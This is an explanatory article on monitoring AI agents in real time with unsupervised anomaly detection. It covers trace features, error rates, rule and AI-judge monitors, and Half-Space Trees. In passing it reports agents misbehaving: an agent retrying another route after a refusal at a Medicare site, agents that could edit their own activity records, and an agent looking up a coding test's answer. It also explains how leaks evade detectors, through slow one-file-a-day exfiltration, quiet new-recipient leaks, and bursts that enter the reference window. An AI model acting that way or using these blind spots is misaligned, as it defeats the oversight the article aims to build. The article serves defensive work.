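# Unsupervised anomaly detection for monitoring AI agents in real time

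## What an unsupervised monitor of an AI agent does

Anomaly detection looks for observations that depart from the usual pattern in a dataset. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and engineers use it to find failing machines. In computer security, the idea goes back to at least 1986, when Dorothy Denning proposed it as a way to spot intruders. An unsupervised detector learns the usual pattern from data that nobody has labeled as good or bad.

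The same idea applies to AI agents, whose activity reaches a monitor as a stream of records. Companies want such monitors but are unsure how to build them. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI named AI agents as their organisation's main investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. Nearly half also rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing what normal agent behaviour is. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject, so its figures are at best a rough guide.

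### Agents, actions and traces

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to generate more. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) lists four abilities that an agent combines: taking in instructions and outside data, planning over several steps, calling tools or running code, and updating its memory based on what happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. A monitor can check a workflow against its script, but it has to learn an agent's normal behaviour by observation because the agent chooses its own steps.

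Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write the agent's choice as a function:

aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T), where hₜ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

At step t, the agent's policy π picks the next action aₜ from the history hₜ, the goal G and the available tools T. The history contains every earlier action a and the observation o it returned. Here, an action is one tool call with its arguments (a file name, a query, a recipient) and its result. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions in one session. Some researchers include more in the record. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of thoughts, actions and results, where a thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

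In a hypothetical example, a company runs a document agent with five tools: search, read_file, query_db, write_file and send_email. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, most of them routine. It typically searches for a contract, reads it, checks a figure in the database and writes a summary. Then, in one session, it reads 40 files from a folder it has never used and emails an address outside the company. The same 41 tool calls could occur because an attacker planted an instruction in a document to make the agent leak files, or because the finance director asked it to send the year's invoices to the auditor.

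### What a monitor can see

The data a monitor can use depends on where it is placed. Liu and colleagues placed theirs at a gateway, which relays the agent's tool calls. A gateway can log each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, but it does not have the agent's prompts or reasoning, which owners often keep confidential.

Logging formats can also leave out the agent's instructions. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes a draft standard for agent logs, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It requires the names of the operation and the model's provider, and calls for the agent's name, identifier and version where these exist. Recording the system instructions and chat history is opt-in, so a company that keeps the defaults may have no record of what anyone asked the agent to do. That information would distinguish the leak from the auditor's invoices.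 According to Help Net Security, a record can show that an agent opened a file, while the assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to.

Programs that the agent starts are even harder to follow. Bühler and colleagues describe a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's own record includes only one command, not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted. Their system, AgentSpy, instead records system calls, the requests that every program makes to the operating system. The document agent cannot run scripts, so each of its 40 reads appears as a separate action, but an agent with command-line access could do all 40 in one action.

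Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are prone to miss an agent that edits its own activity records. That is a good reason to collect those records somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Anomalies, scores and error rates

The terms in the table below are used throughout work on anomaly detection. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which the table explains in plain language. The numbers are invented.

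| Term | Meaning | Example from the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A data point that departs from a model of normal behaviour | The agent reads from a folder it has never used |
| Unsupervised | Learning without examples labelled normal or harmful | The detector receives last week's actions with no note of which were fine |
| Online | Scoring and learning from each data point as it arrives, without retraining on a stored dataset | The detector scores and learns from the 9:00 search before the 9:01 file read arrives |
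| Anomaly score | A number that ranks data points by how unusual they are | On a scale where high means unusual, a routine search gets 0.2 and the outside email 0.9 |
| Threshold | The score beyond which the monitor raises an alert | At a threshold of 0.8, the email triggers an alert and the search does not |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless data points that the monitor flags | The monitor flags 100 of 10,000 harmless actions, or 1% |
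| Precision | The share of flagged data points that are real problems | Of 50 alerts, 5 are real problems, or 10% |
| AUROC | The chance that a random problem case ranks as more unusual than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing | The outside email ranks above 95% of harmless actions, for an AUROC of 0.95 |

Depending on the method, unusual actions get either low or high scores. They score low if the method counts how many past actions resemble the new one, and high if it measures how improbable the new action is.

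Some actions are unusual only in context. For example, an email to an outside address is ordinary for an agent that answers customers but odd for one that files contracts. Other actions are unusual only as a group, so reading 40 files in a row from a new folder means more than reading one. Arora described a real case of this kind, in which an OpenAI agent met a refusal at the Australian Medicare website and then tried another way in. He argued that the monitoring system should have treated the refusal and the second attempt together as a warning sign, which a detector that scores each action alone cannot do.

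Learning from unlabelled data also carries a risk. If the document agent was already leaking files last week, the training data includes those leaks, and the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

Error rates are easy to misread when problems are rare. Suppose that all 41 actions in the suspicious session are part of a real leak and that the other 9,959 actions that day are harmless. A false positive rate of 1% then produces about 100 false alarms. If the detector also flags all 41 bad actions, its precision is 41 out of 141, or 29%. If it flags only the email, its precision drops to 1 out of 101, or about 1%, although the false positive rate is the same. A high AUROC can be even more misleading. At an AUROC of 0.95, someone reading down the ranked list would go through an average of about 500 harmless actions before reaching any given bad one.

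### Rules, judges and detectors

A company can monitor its agent with written rules, a second AI model that judges the trace, or a detector of unusual behaviour.

A rule specifies in advance an action the agent must never take, such as reading a private key. A single forbidden call is enough to justify an alert, the same call always gets the same result, and the alert can include the rule that matched. Bühler and colleagues tested general-purpose rules of this kind on agents that ran malicious add-on instructions. The rules detected four of the five categories of attack, with no false positives across 50 runs. That is a strong result, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm in, say, one session in thirty. A company that can specify exactly what is forbidden should probably start with a rule.

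Liu and colleagues argue that writing a comprehensive set of rules takes extensive manual work and still leaves gaps that attacks can get through. A ban on outside email would stop the document agent's leak, but it would also block every legitimate message to a client. The 40 file reads would break no rule unless someone had already written one covering that folder.

An AI judge can check an action against the user's request, which neither of the other two methods does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge built into the company's coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to block each risky action before it runs. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete a batch of shared ones, the judge can block the deletion because the user never clearly authorised it. Anthropic also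 tried a version that read the tool calls without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A detector of unusual behaviour that works from tool calls alone also can't tell whether the user asked for an action.

The judge first applies a quick yes-or-no filter, then uses slower written reasoning on whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports the judge's false positive rate and its false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

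| Test set | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the 17% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Anthropic has nonetheless made the judge the default in Claude Code, as Vorwerck (2026) announced in August in *Running auto mode in production*. Vorwerck wrote that in internal evaluations the judge caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they approved commands by hand. That is a weak comparison, since users accept 93% of those requests.

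Judges have two weaknesses that matter for the document agent. First, they are expensive to run, so Anthropic does not send its judge actions that cannot change anything, including file reads. Under that policy, the judge would examine the email but none of the 40 reads. Second, a judge may not recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the answer to a coding test in the project's history. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the issue.

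The main argument for a detector of unusual behaviour is that it needs no such description. It compares each action with what the agent has done before, so nobody has to foresee the new folder. It also takes little computation. A forest of 25 decision trees, each 15 levels deep, can score an action with 375 comparisons between numbers, while a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it reads. A company can therefore score all 10,000 actions, including reads, and the alert may come while the agent is still working through the folder, before it sends anything.

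The detector cannot identify the reason for unusual behaviour, so it would flag the auditor's invoices as readily as the theft. Security teams already have this problem when they monitor people. In the Abnormal AI survey, one healthcare security leader described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. A system that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users' legitimate logins.

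A detector that takes little compute often makes most sense as a first filter. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, Google's product for monitoring agents uses lightweight statistical models to pick out sessions for more intensive analysis. Detectors that read a model's internal activations are a different method because they need access to the model itself. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) discusses MindGuard, a detector that reads the model's attention and so needs the same access.

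### Flagging events and reviewing records

People use "unsupervised monitoring" for two jobs that have little in common in practice: flagging single events as they happen, and searching finished traces for patterns that a person ought to look at. Zhong and colleagues use the term for the second job. Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of stored traces, and they measure how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching a confirmed problem.

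Good performance at either after-the-fact review or live detection is weak evidence of good performance at the other. A review tool can compare all the recorded actions and rank them by how unusual they are. If a real problem is ranked fourth, the reviewer loses only a few minutes. A live detector can compare each action only with earlier ones and must classify it immediately, 10,000 times a day, so its false positive rate determines whether people will tolerate using it.

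Live monitors also differ in how quickly they can intervene. Anthropic's judge holds an action back until it has produced a verdict. Google's service analyses the logs separately, in what the company calls near real time, so the agent never waits. An alert may therefore arrive after the action has run, and people then need time to respond. Just over half of the respondents to the Abnormal AI survey said that their organisations typically took at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. To stop the document agent's email from being sent, a monitor has to score the call before it runs, when the tool's name and arguments are available but its result is not.

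## Turning an agent's actions into data a detector can score

Most anomaly detectors take a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and return a score. A tool call consists of names, text and times, so someone has to choose the numbers that represent it. Two actions with the same vector get the same score from any detector. In *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs*, Larroche, Mazel and Clémençon (2021) warn that simplifying computer logs to suit a standard detector can discard information that no algorithm can recover.

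### What to log

A detector needs more than the names and times of tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, the record of each call contains the tool's name, its full arguments, its response and the response's length. It also includes a hash of the arguments, a number computed from their text by a fixed formula. Hashes reveal exact repeats but not similarity, since calls on two files in the same folder usually have unrelated hashes.

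The document agent's log should also include the session ID, the agent's version, and the times of both the call and the response, because with only one timestamp it is hard to tell a slow database from a slow agent. The log should include refused calls too. If a gateway had recorded only completed calls in the Australian Medicare case, the refusal would be missing and the agent's second attempt would look like its first.

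Recipients, folders and hosts are worth storing in separate fields so a detector can check whether they are new. A company that cannot keep the text of emails for privacy reasons can still record that the recipient was new.

### Scoring an action, a window or a session

Scoring each action separately gives the earliest warning and points to the exact call. Larroche and colleagues do this for events in a company's computer network. Their system, Decades, splits the probability of a remote login into steps:

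P(method, source, destination | user) = P(method | user) × P(source | user, method) × P(destination | user, method, source)

An event can have a low probability without being unusual. If the document agent emails 200 clients equally often, each client has a probability of only 0.5%. Decades therefore adds up the probabilities of every option that is no more likely than the one observed. For any of the 200 clients, that sum is 100%, so the choice of recipient adds nothing to the anomaly score. The score is the average negative logarithm of these sums, adjusted for the type of event, and a high score means the event is unusual.

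Larroche and colleagues tested Decades on about 10.5 million logins from a real network, 473 of which belonged to a staged attack. The model generally did better than three earlier methods. It learned without labels, but the researchers chose its settings to maximise detection performance, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

Many earlier systems instead added up each user's actions over a given period. Larroche and colleagues object that such totals lose the combinations. For example, a daily total of six folders and six recipients does not show whether the document agent sent payroll files to a client.

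To catch a run like the 40 file reads, a detector can score a window, a fixed number of consecutive actions treated as one data point. Scoring the whole session uses the most information, but the score comes too late to stop any of the actions. The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection* classifies a session only after its last call, which suits an audit.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how well a coding agent's failures can be predicted before a run ends. They trained a classifier on labelled runs of SWE-agent. Its AUROC was 0.657 after a tenth of the run, 0.726 at the halfway point and 0.773 at the end. Because the classifier was trained with labels, these figures show how much information the early steps contain, not how well an unsupervised detector would use it.

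A sensible default for a live monitor is a short window that ends with the call the agent is about to make. That call has no response yet, so features based on responses have to come from earlier calls. The window should also stay within one session. Some sessions are shorter than the window. In ATBench, a collection of agent traces for safety research, the median session has two or three tool calls. The monitor can fill the missing places with zeros, but it then needs a separate feature for the number of actions so far.

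### Two windows as vectors

Suppose the window is five actions long. On a normal day, the document agent runs search, read_file, read_file, query_db and send_email, and the email goes to a colleague. In the odd session, the last five actions are four reads from the new folder and the email to the outside address. In a third, less obvious leak, the agent runs the same five tools as on a normal day but emails the result to an outsider.

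Counting tools is simple. Describing their order takes a little more work. One way is to estimate how often each tool follows each other tool, then convert the probability into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. High surprisal means rare. With five tools, the estimate is:

P(next tool | last tool) = (number of times next followed last + 1) / (number of times anything followed last + 5)

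The added 1 prevents a transition that has never occurred from getting a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Cho and colleagues use the same correction. Suppose 1,000 past reads were followed by another read 400 times, a database query 350 times and an email 5 times. A second read then has a surprisal of log₂(1005/401), or 1.3 bits, while an email straight after a read has a surprisal of log₂(1005/6), or 7.4 bits. If a read follows a search 80% of the time and an email follows a query 25% of the time, the normal window averages 1.3 bits across its four transitions and the odd one averages 2.8 bits.

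The full vectors might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Normal window | Odd session | Quieter leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| search calls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| read_file calls | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| query_db calls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| write_file calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| send_email calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average surprisal of transitions (bits) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Seconds from first call to last | 50 | 12 | 50 |
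| Kilobytes read | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| Refused calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads from new folders | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New recipients | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The odd session differs from the normal window in eight of the eleven features. The quieter leak differs in only one, the new recipient. A detector that uses only tool counts would give the leak the same score as normal work.

A folder or recipient counts as new here if it does not appear in the reference window, the set of recent data points the detector uses to define normal behaviour. The table's values depend on the detector keeping its list of known folders and recipients fixed until the session ends. If an online detector instead added a folder to the list as soon as the agent opened it, only the first of the 40 reads would count as new, and the table's entry of 4 would become 0.

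### What each feature reveals and hides

Tool counts show a change in the mix of work, such as when an agent suddenly does nothing but read, but they omit the order of the calls and their arguments. Transitions from one call to the next capture some of the order, and agents' actions are regular enough for this to be informative. In the SWE-agent runs, Cho and colleagues found that knowing the previous action cut the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06.

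Despite that regularity, transitions were not much better than counts at predicting failure. With labelled training data, counts reached an AUROC of 0.694 on SWE-agent and transitions reached 0.698. On SWE-smith, another collection of coding runs, both reached 0.708. Transitions also cover only neighbouring actions. If the document agent reads a payroll file, queries the database and then sends an email, each transition looks ordinary, although sending an email after reading the payroll file may be the problem.

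Timing and volume reveal bursts and bulk copying. But a large contract or a slow server can produce the same numbers, and a stolen password is only a few bytes, so volume may not reveal the theft. Refused calls can reveal an agent testing the limits of its access, but they also pile up when an administrator misconfigures a permission. An agent with overly broad access may never be refused.

New destinations are the most direct sign of the document agent's leak, but they are also a common cause of false alarms. Larroche and colleagues note that people often connect to new computers for legitimate reasons, and they suggest checking whether similar users already connect to them. For the document agent, that could mean giving less weight to a new address if other agents in the company regularly write to it.

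None of these features describes what a document or message is about, so a monitor can also use a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With embeddings, the monitor can detect that the agent is searching for passwords instead of contracts, but it can miss a small change, such as one altered digit in an account number, because the rest of the text stays the same.

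### Metadata compared with content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection* measured how much the text of tool arguments and responses adds to detection based on metadata. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The anomalies are the attacked sessions, in which an attacker changed a tool's arguments, its response or both. One set of features used metadata: the tool's name, the hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The other used separate embeddings of the first 512 characters of the arguments and of the response, each with 384 dimensions.

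The classifiers were trained on sessions labelled normal or attacked and tested on tasks that did not appear in training. With metadata, the AUROC was 0.640. With content, it was 0.917, and the classifier caught 77% of attacked sessions while flagging 11% of normal ones. The metadata result varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106, but the gap between the two AUROCs is more than twice that.

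The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly don't change which tools the agent calls, so it makes sense that tool names helped little. Other metadata could still be useful. The features tested did not include timing, refusals or whether a destination was new, and a hash cannot supply the last of these. A fairer test for the document agent would add those features.

Writing style may also explain part of the content result. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while every attack targeted only GLM-4-Flash. The embeddings of that model's text could differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the attack, a possibility acknowledged in the study.

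The results by attack type matter more for a monitor that has to act before a call runs. In one run, the classifier caught 87% of sessions where the attacker changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 sessions where only the arguments changed. Replacing one file path or identifier barely changes the embedding. The document agent's new recipient is this kind of change, so a separate feature for new recipients is worth keeping even when the monitor has embeddings.

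Much of this performance depended on labels. In a separate comparison with content features, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.944 with all the training labels to 0.800 with a tenth of them and 0.584 with a hundredth. An unsupervised detector has none. Most of the 768 numbers in each call's embedding probably describe the subject of the task, so a detector without labels may flag an unusual topic more readily than an attack. One simple remedy is to replace the embedding with a single feature, its distance from the average embedding of past calls to the same tool. This feature still indicates unusual text without swamping the other ten or so features, but it is unlikely to match the labelled results.

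### Scoring the order of actions without labels

Cho and colleagues come closer to a test without labels. They turned agent traces into finite-state machines, which map the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. Their method first gives each message a short tag, such as "search" or "edit", and combines the traces into a tree in which traces that start with the same tags share a path. It then merges all the points reached by the same tag. Finally, it drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

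Each state in the resulting machine records the last action, so SWE-agent's 24 labels produce 25 states, including the start. Nearly every trace fits the machine, whether or not the agent succeeded, so the share of a trace that fits predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). Scores that measure how the agent moves between states are more useful.

Cho and colleagues combined five such measures into what they call an unsupervised anomaly score. The measures cover transitions missing from the machine, unusual amounts of time in particular states, an unusual final state, excessive looping and unusual length. The researchers also tested scores based on only the last few transitions. The table gives the AUROC for both approaches and for two of the five measures on their own.

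| Score | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| All five measures combined | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Looping alone | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Final state alone | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| Last 3 transitions | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Last 10 transitions | 0.825 | 0.590 |

In this experiment, an anomaly is a failed task, which is a poor stand-in for harmful behaviour. Failures also aren't rare in the SWE-agent data, where about 84% of runs fail. All ten of the highest-scoring SWE-agent runs were failures, but ten runs picked at random would all be failures about 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, where a quarter of runs fail, only two of the top ten had failed, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random picks.

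The 0.825 for the last ten transitions needs care because the final transitions of a finished SWE-agent run include whether the agent submitted its work, which is a strong sign of success. A live monitor does not have that information. Cho and colleagues also give no formula for either score, so it is hard to check whether labels influenced details such as the weights. For ATBench, their only dataset with safety labels, they report an AUROC of 0.894 for a classifier trained on those labels, but no unsupervised score.

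The SWE-smith results show that adding features can make a detector worse. Looping alone did better than all five measures together, and the final state did worse than guessing. Without labels, a developer has no direct way to find out which feature is hurting detection.

### How long the window should be

Averaging dilutes a single bad step. If most steps have a typical surprisal and one exceeds it by d bits, the average over n steps rises by d/n. In the odd session, the move from reading to emailing has a surprisal about 6 bits higher than an ordinary read. This raises the average by 1.5 bits over a short window of four transitions, but by only 0.15 bits over the session's 40. The session's average of 1.5 bits is close to the normal window's 1.3.

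Taking the maximum avoids this, because the 7.4-bit step stands out however long the session is. Cho and colleagues use both the average and the largest surprisal as features in their classifier, which is trained on labelled data. But the maximum tends to make long sessions look suspicious even when nothing is wrong, because a transition that occurs once in 200 steps will turn up about twice in a session of 400. Comparing windows of equal length removes most of this bias.

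An earlier system, *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024), shows that a few well-chosen features can be useful and that choosing a window is difficult. It was used to detect abnormal taxi and ship routes, and abnormal landings by a simulated spacecraft. A model was trained to imitate normal behaviour, and each window of decisions was then reduced to two numbers. The first measures how far the chosen actions fell short of those the model rated best. The second measures how steadily the model's estimate of the situation improved over time, as it should when a taxi approaches its destination. An isolation forest was then used to find unusual pairs of numbers, based on how few random cuts separated each pair from the others.

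Wang and colleagues measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught and has a maximum of 100%. On taxi routes with artificial detours, adding the two features raised an isolation forest's score from 35% to 80%. For ships, which had many more possible destinations, the score rose from 19% to only 40%. A general-purpose AI agent resembles the ships more than the taxis, since its goal changes with every request. Wang and colleagues trained their method only on trips they knew to be normal, although they call it unsupervised, and they tuned every method for the best F1 score.

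Longer windows for the first feature made detours harder to detect but made small random errors spread across a whole trip easier to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that detours are concentrated in a short period, so a long window dilutes them, while scattered errors add up over time. Longer windows for the second feature tended to hide small deviations.

If the document agent copies 40 files in a minute, the burst stands out in a window of five actions. If it copies one file a day for 40 days, the pattern is missed, because no window of five actions, or even of a whole day, contains more than one of those copies. To catch the slower pattern, the monitor would need a running count, such as the number of different files the agent has opened in that folder over the past two months. A practical design would add a few such counts to the vector alongside the short window, so that each new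 action's score reflects both the last minute and the last several weeks.

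## Half-Space Trees: scoring by how many recent points fall nearby

Once each window of actions is a vector, a simple way to score a new window is to count how many recent ones resemble it. Comparing it with every stored vector would be slow and take more memory every day, so *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (Tan, Ting and Liu, 2011) uses an algorithm called Streaming Half-Space Trees. The algorithm divides the space of possible vectors into regions before any data arrives, then counts the points that land in each region. Points in more crowded regions get higher scores, so a low score means the window is unusual.

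### Mass as a ranking measure

The algorithm ranks points by mass, the number of data points in a region. Tan and colleagues took this measure from *Mass estimation and its applications* (Ting, Zhou and colleagues, 2010). Many other detectors use density, which is mass divided by volume, or the distance to a point's nearest neighbours.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* (Ting, 2010) argues that distance and density measures both fail when anomalies come in tight groups. Suppose a thief makes 20 almost identical card payments. Each one has close neighbours and lies in a dense area, so it can look more normal than 1,000 honest payments that vary widely. The document agent's 40 file reads could look normal for the same reason.

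Ting's report tests this on 1,850 normal points and a separate cluster of 150 anomalies that was packed more tightly in each round. The same type of tree ranked the points by mass, by distance and by density. Once the normal points were more than three times as spread out as the anomalies, ranking by density did worse than guessing. Ranking by mass stayed almost perfect even at ten times the spread. On twelve benchmark datasets, mass had a higher AUROC than density on nine, tied on one and lost on two. The people who proposed the measure also designed these tests, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

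### Building the trees before any data arrives

To build the trees, the algorithm needs only the range of each feature. The developer first rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. For each tree, the algorithm then draws a random number s between 0 and 1 for each feature and gives that feature the working range

s ± 2 × max(s, 1 − s)

This range always covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is two to four times as wide. The first cut on a feature falls at the range's midpoint, s, which is a random place within the data, so the trees differ from one another.

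To grow a tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random and cuts its working range at the midpoint. It repeats this in both halves until every branch reaches depth h. Each node stands for one region, and the tree has 2ʰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. A second cut on the same feature lands at the edge of the data or outside it, so it usually separates no points. A feature therefore needs three cuts on a path before the tree divides it much more finely than "low" and "high".

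Rescaling needs care because the maximum chosen for a feature affects how likely a cut is to separate normal values from suspicious ones. If the developer sets the maximum for data read at 1,000 kilobytes, the first cut on that feature has a 60% chance of falling between a normal 300 kilobytes and a suspicious 900. If the maximum is a gigabyte, the chance is 0.06%. Taking logarithms first, on a scale from one kilobyte to one gigabyte, raises it to about 8%.

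### Counting, scoring and swapping

Each node stores two counts. The count r covers the reference window, and the count l covers the latest window, which is still filling up. In this section, a point is one five-action window of the document agent, so a reference window of 250 points holds 250 of those. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Send the first 250 points down every tree and add 1 to r at each node they pass through. These points get no score.
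2. For each new point, follow the cuts down each tree until the point stops, and read r at that node.
3. Send the same point all the way to the bottom of each tree, and add 1 to l at each node it passes through.
4. After 250 new points, copy every l into r, reset l to zero and return to step 2.

When the algorithm scores a point, the point stops at the bottom of the tree or at the first node where r is no higher than a size limit. The limit ensures that the score comes from a node with a reasonable number of points. If k is the depth of the node where the point stops, then

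score(x) = sum over all trees of r × 2ᵏ

The factor of 2ᵏ makes it possible to compare nodes at different depths. Every cut halves a region, so a node at depth k has a volume of V/2ᵏ, where V is the volume of the tree's whole working space. If the reference window holds ψ points, the density at that node is the share of points there divided by the volume:

density ≈ (r/ψ) / (V/2ᵏ) = r × 2ᵏ / (ψV)

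ψ and V are the same for every node in a tree, so within one tree r × 2ᵏ ranks points in the same order as this density estimate. If the points were spread evenly over the working space, each cut would halve both the count and the volume, so with 250 points the score would be 250 at every depth.

The estimate is coarse because all points that stop at the same node get the same score. V also varies from tree to tree, so the sum gives more weight to trees with larger working spaces. Mondrian Pólya forests, covered later, put mass and density into a full probability model.

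This score is close to density, yet it does well on the tight clusters that Ting says density gets wrong, probably because of the size limit. If a cluster has fewer points than the limit, each of its points stops moving down the tree as soon as a cut separates the cluster from the rest, no matter how tightly packed the cluster is.

### One tree by hand

This example uses a tree of depth 3 and a size limit of 25. Kilobytes read range from 0 to 1,000, average surprisal from 0 to 5 bits, and reads from new folders from 0 to 5. The random draws for these features are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, which put the first cut on each feature at 600 kilobytes, 2 bits and 2.5 reads. The two windows are the normal and odd ones from the previous section, and the counts are invented.

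| Depth | Cut | Normal window | Odd session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | r = 250 | r = 250 |
| 1 | Kilobytes read, at 600 | 300 is below the cut; r = 230 | 900 is above the cut; r = 20, so it stops |
| 2 | Average surprisal, at 2 bits | 1.3 is below the cut; r = 210 | |
| 3 | Reads from new folders, at 2.5 | 0 is below the cut; r = 208, and it stops at the bottom | |
| Score | | 208 × 2³ = 1,664 | 20 × 2¹ = 40 |

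Evenly spread points would score 250. The normal window scores almost seven times that, and the odd window scores about a sixth of 250. The odd window stopped before the cut on new folders, so in this tree it scores low only because the agent read so much data.

The quieter leak also scores 1,664. It matches the normal window on all three features, and this tree has no cut on new recipients.

### Default settings and costs

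Tan and colleagues use 25 trees of depth 15, a reference window of 250 points and a size limit of a tenth of the window, or 25 points. If the program updates the counts separately from scoring, each point takes up to 750 comparisons, twice the figure for scoring alone. For t trees of depth h and a window of ψ points, the average time per point grows in proportion to t(h + 1). In the worst case, when a swap is due, it grows in proportion to t(h + ψ). Neither depends on how long the stream has been running. On a 3 GHz Pentium computer, the algorithm processed 567,497 points in 48 seconds, or about 12,000 a second. At that speed, the document agent's 10,000 daily actions would take less than a second.

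Memory grows as O(t2ʰ), so each extra level of depth doubles it. With the default settings, a tree has 65,535 nodes and the forest has about 1.6 million. At 16 bytes per node, the forest takes up about 26 megabytes. Five more levels would raise that to about 840 megabytes.

Most of this memory goes unused, because 250 points can occupy at most 250 of a tree's 32,768 bottom nodes. *SampleHST* (2022) applies the method to records of calls between software services, which resemble agent traces. It uses a variant that saves memory and time by not cutting further where few points remain. The shape of these trees depends on the data, so building them uses the first day's records.

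Software packages differ from the paper and from each other, so a threshold that works with one package will probably not work with another. In *HalfSpaceTrees* from CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, a high score means the point is unusual. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.anomaly_detection.HalfSpaceTrees* has a default size limit of 50. PySAD, another Python library, has a default window of 100 and no size limit. It adds up r × 2ᵏ over every node on the path, then reverses the sign so that a higher score means a more unusual point.

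### The original experiments

Tan and colleagues tested the algorithm on six datasets, averaging 30 runs on each. They also ran a version that kept the counts from the first 250 points forever. For comparison, they used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a labeled stream. It received the correct label for every point immediately after scoring it, an advantage no live monitor would have. The table gives the AUROC for each.

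| Dataset | Features | Anomalies | Counts never updated | Counts updated | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP (web traffic) | 3 | 0.4% | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| SMTP (email traffic) | 3 | 0.03% | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.858 |
| SMTP, then HTTP | 3 | 0.35% | 0.387 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Covertype | 10 | 0.9% | 0.854 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Mulcross (artificial) | 4 | 10% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
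| Shuttle | 9 | 7% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

With updates, the algorithm beat the Hoeffding tree on four of the six datasets, although some margins were tiny. The Hoeffding tree also took about 3.5 to 5 times as long.

The SMTP result is the most relevant to agents because attacks are rare in that dataset, making up about 30 of its 95,156 points. At an AUROC of 0.875, about 12,000 harmless points rank above each attack on average.

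The paper says the method trains only on normal data, but the printed algorithm adds every arriving point to the counts and has no step for removing anomalies. A monitor without labels has to work this way too, so if the experiments filtered out the attacks, the published figures are somewhat too favourable.

Tan and colleagues also report that the settings matter little once the forest is large. Their published evidence for window size, depth and size limit comes from Shuttle, a dataset with little or no drift, so it only weakly supports using a window of 250 on an agent whose work changes from hour to hour.

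### Learning in steps

The single-pass algorithm processes each point once and then discards it. New points go into l, but the scores depend on r, so the model of normal behaviour used for scoring changes only when r does, at the swap. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) describes the two windows as "tumbling", meaning that they follow one another without overlapping. If the document agent works around the clock and each of its 10,000 daily actions completes a new point, a swap happens every 36 minutes.

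The delay is useful during a burst because the detector usually scores all 40 suspicious reads against counts from before the burst began. There is about a 16% chance that a swap falls in the middle of the burst, in which case the detector scores the later reads against counts that include the earlier ones.

After the swap, the reference window includes the burst. Its 40 points exceed the size limit of 25, so they no longer stop early. If they are nearly identical, they may stay together to the bottom of a tree, where they score 40 × 2¹⁵, or about 1.3 million. A second leak of the same kind in the next 36 minutes could therefore look routine.

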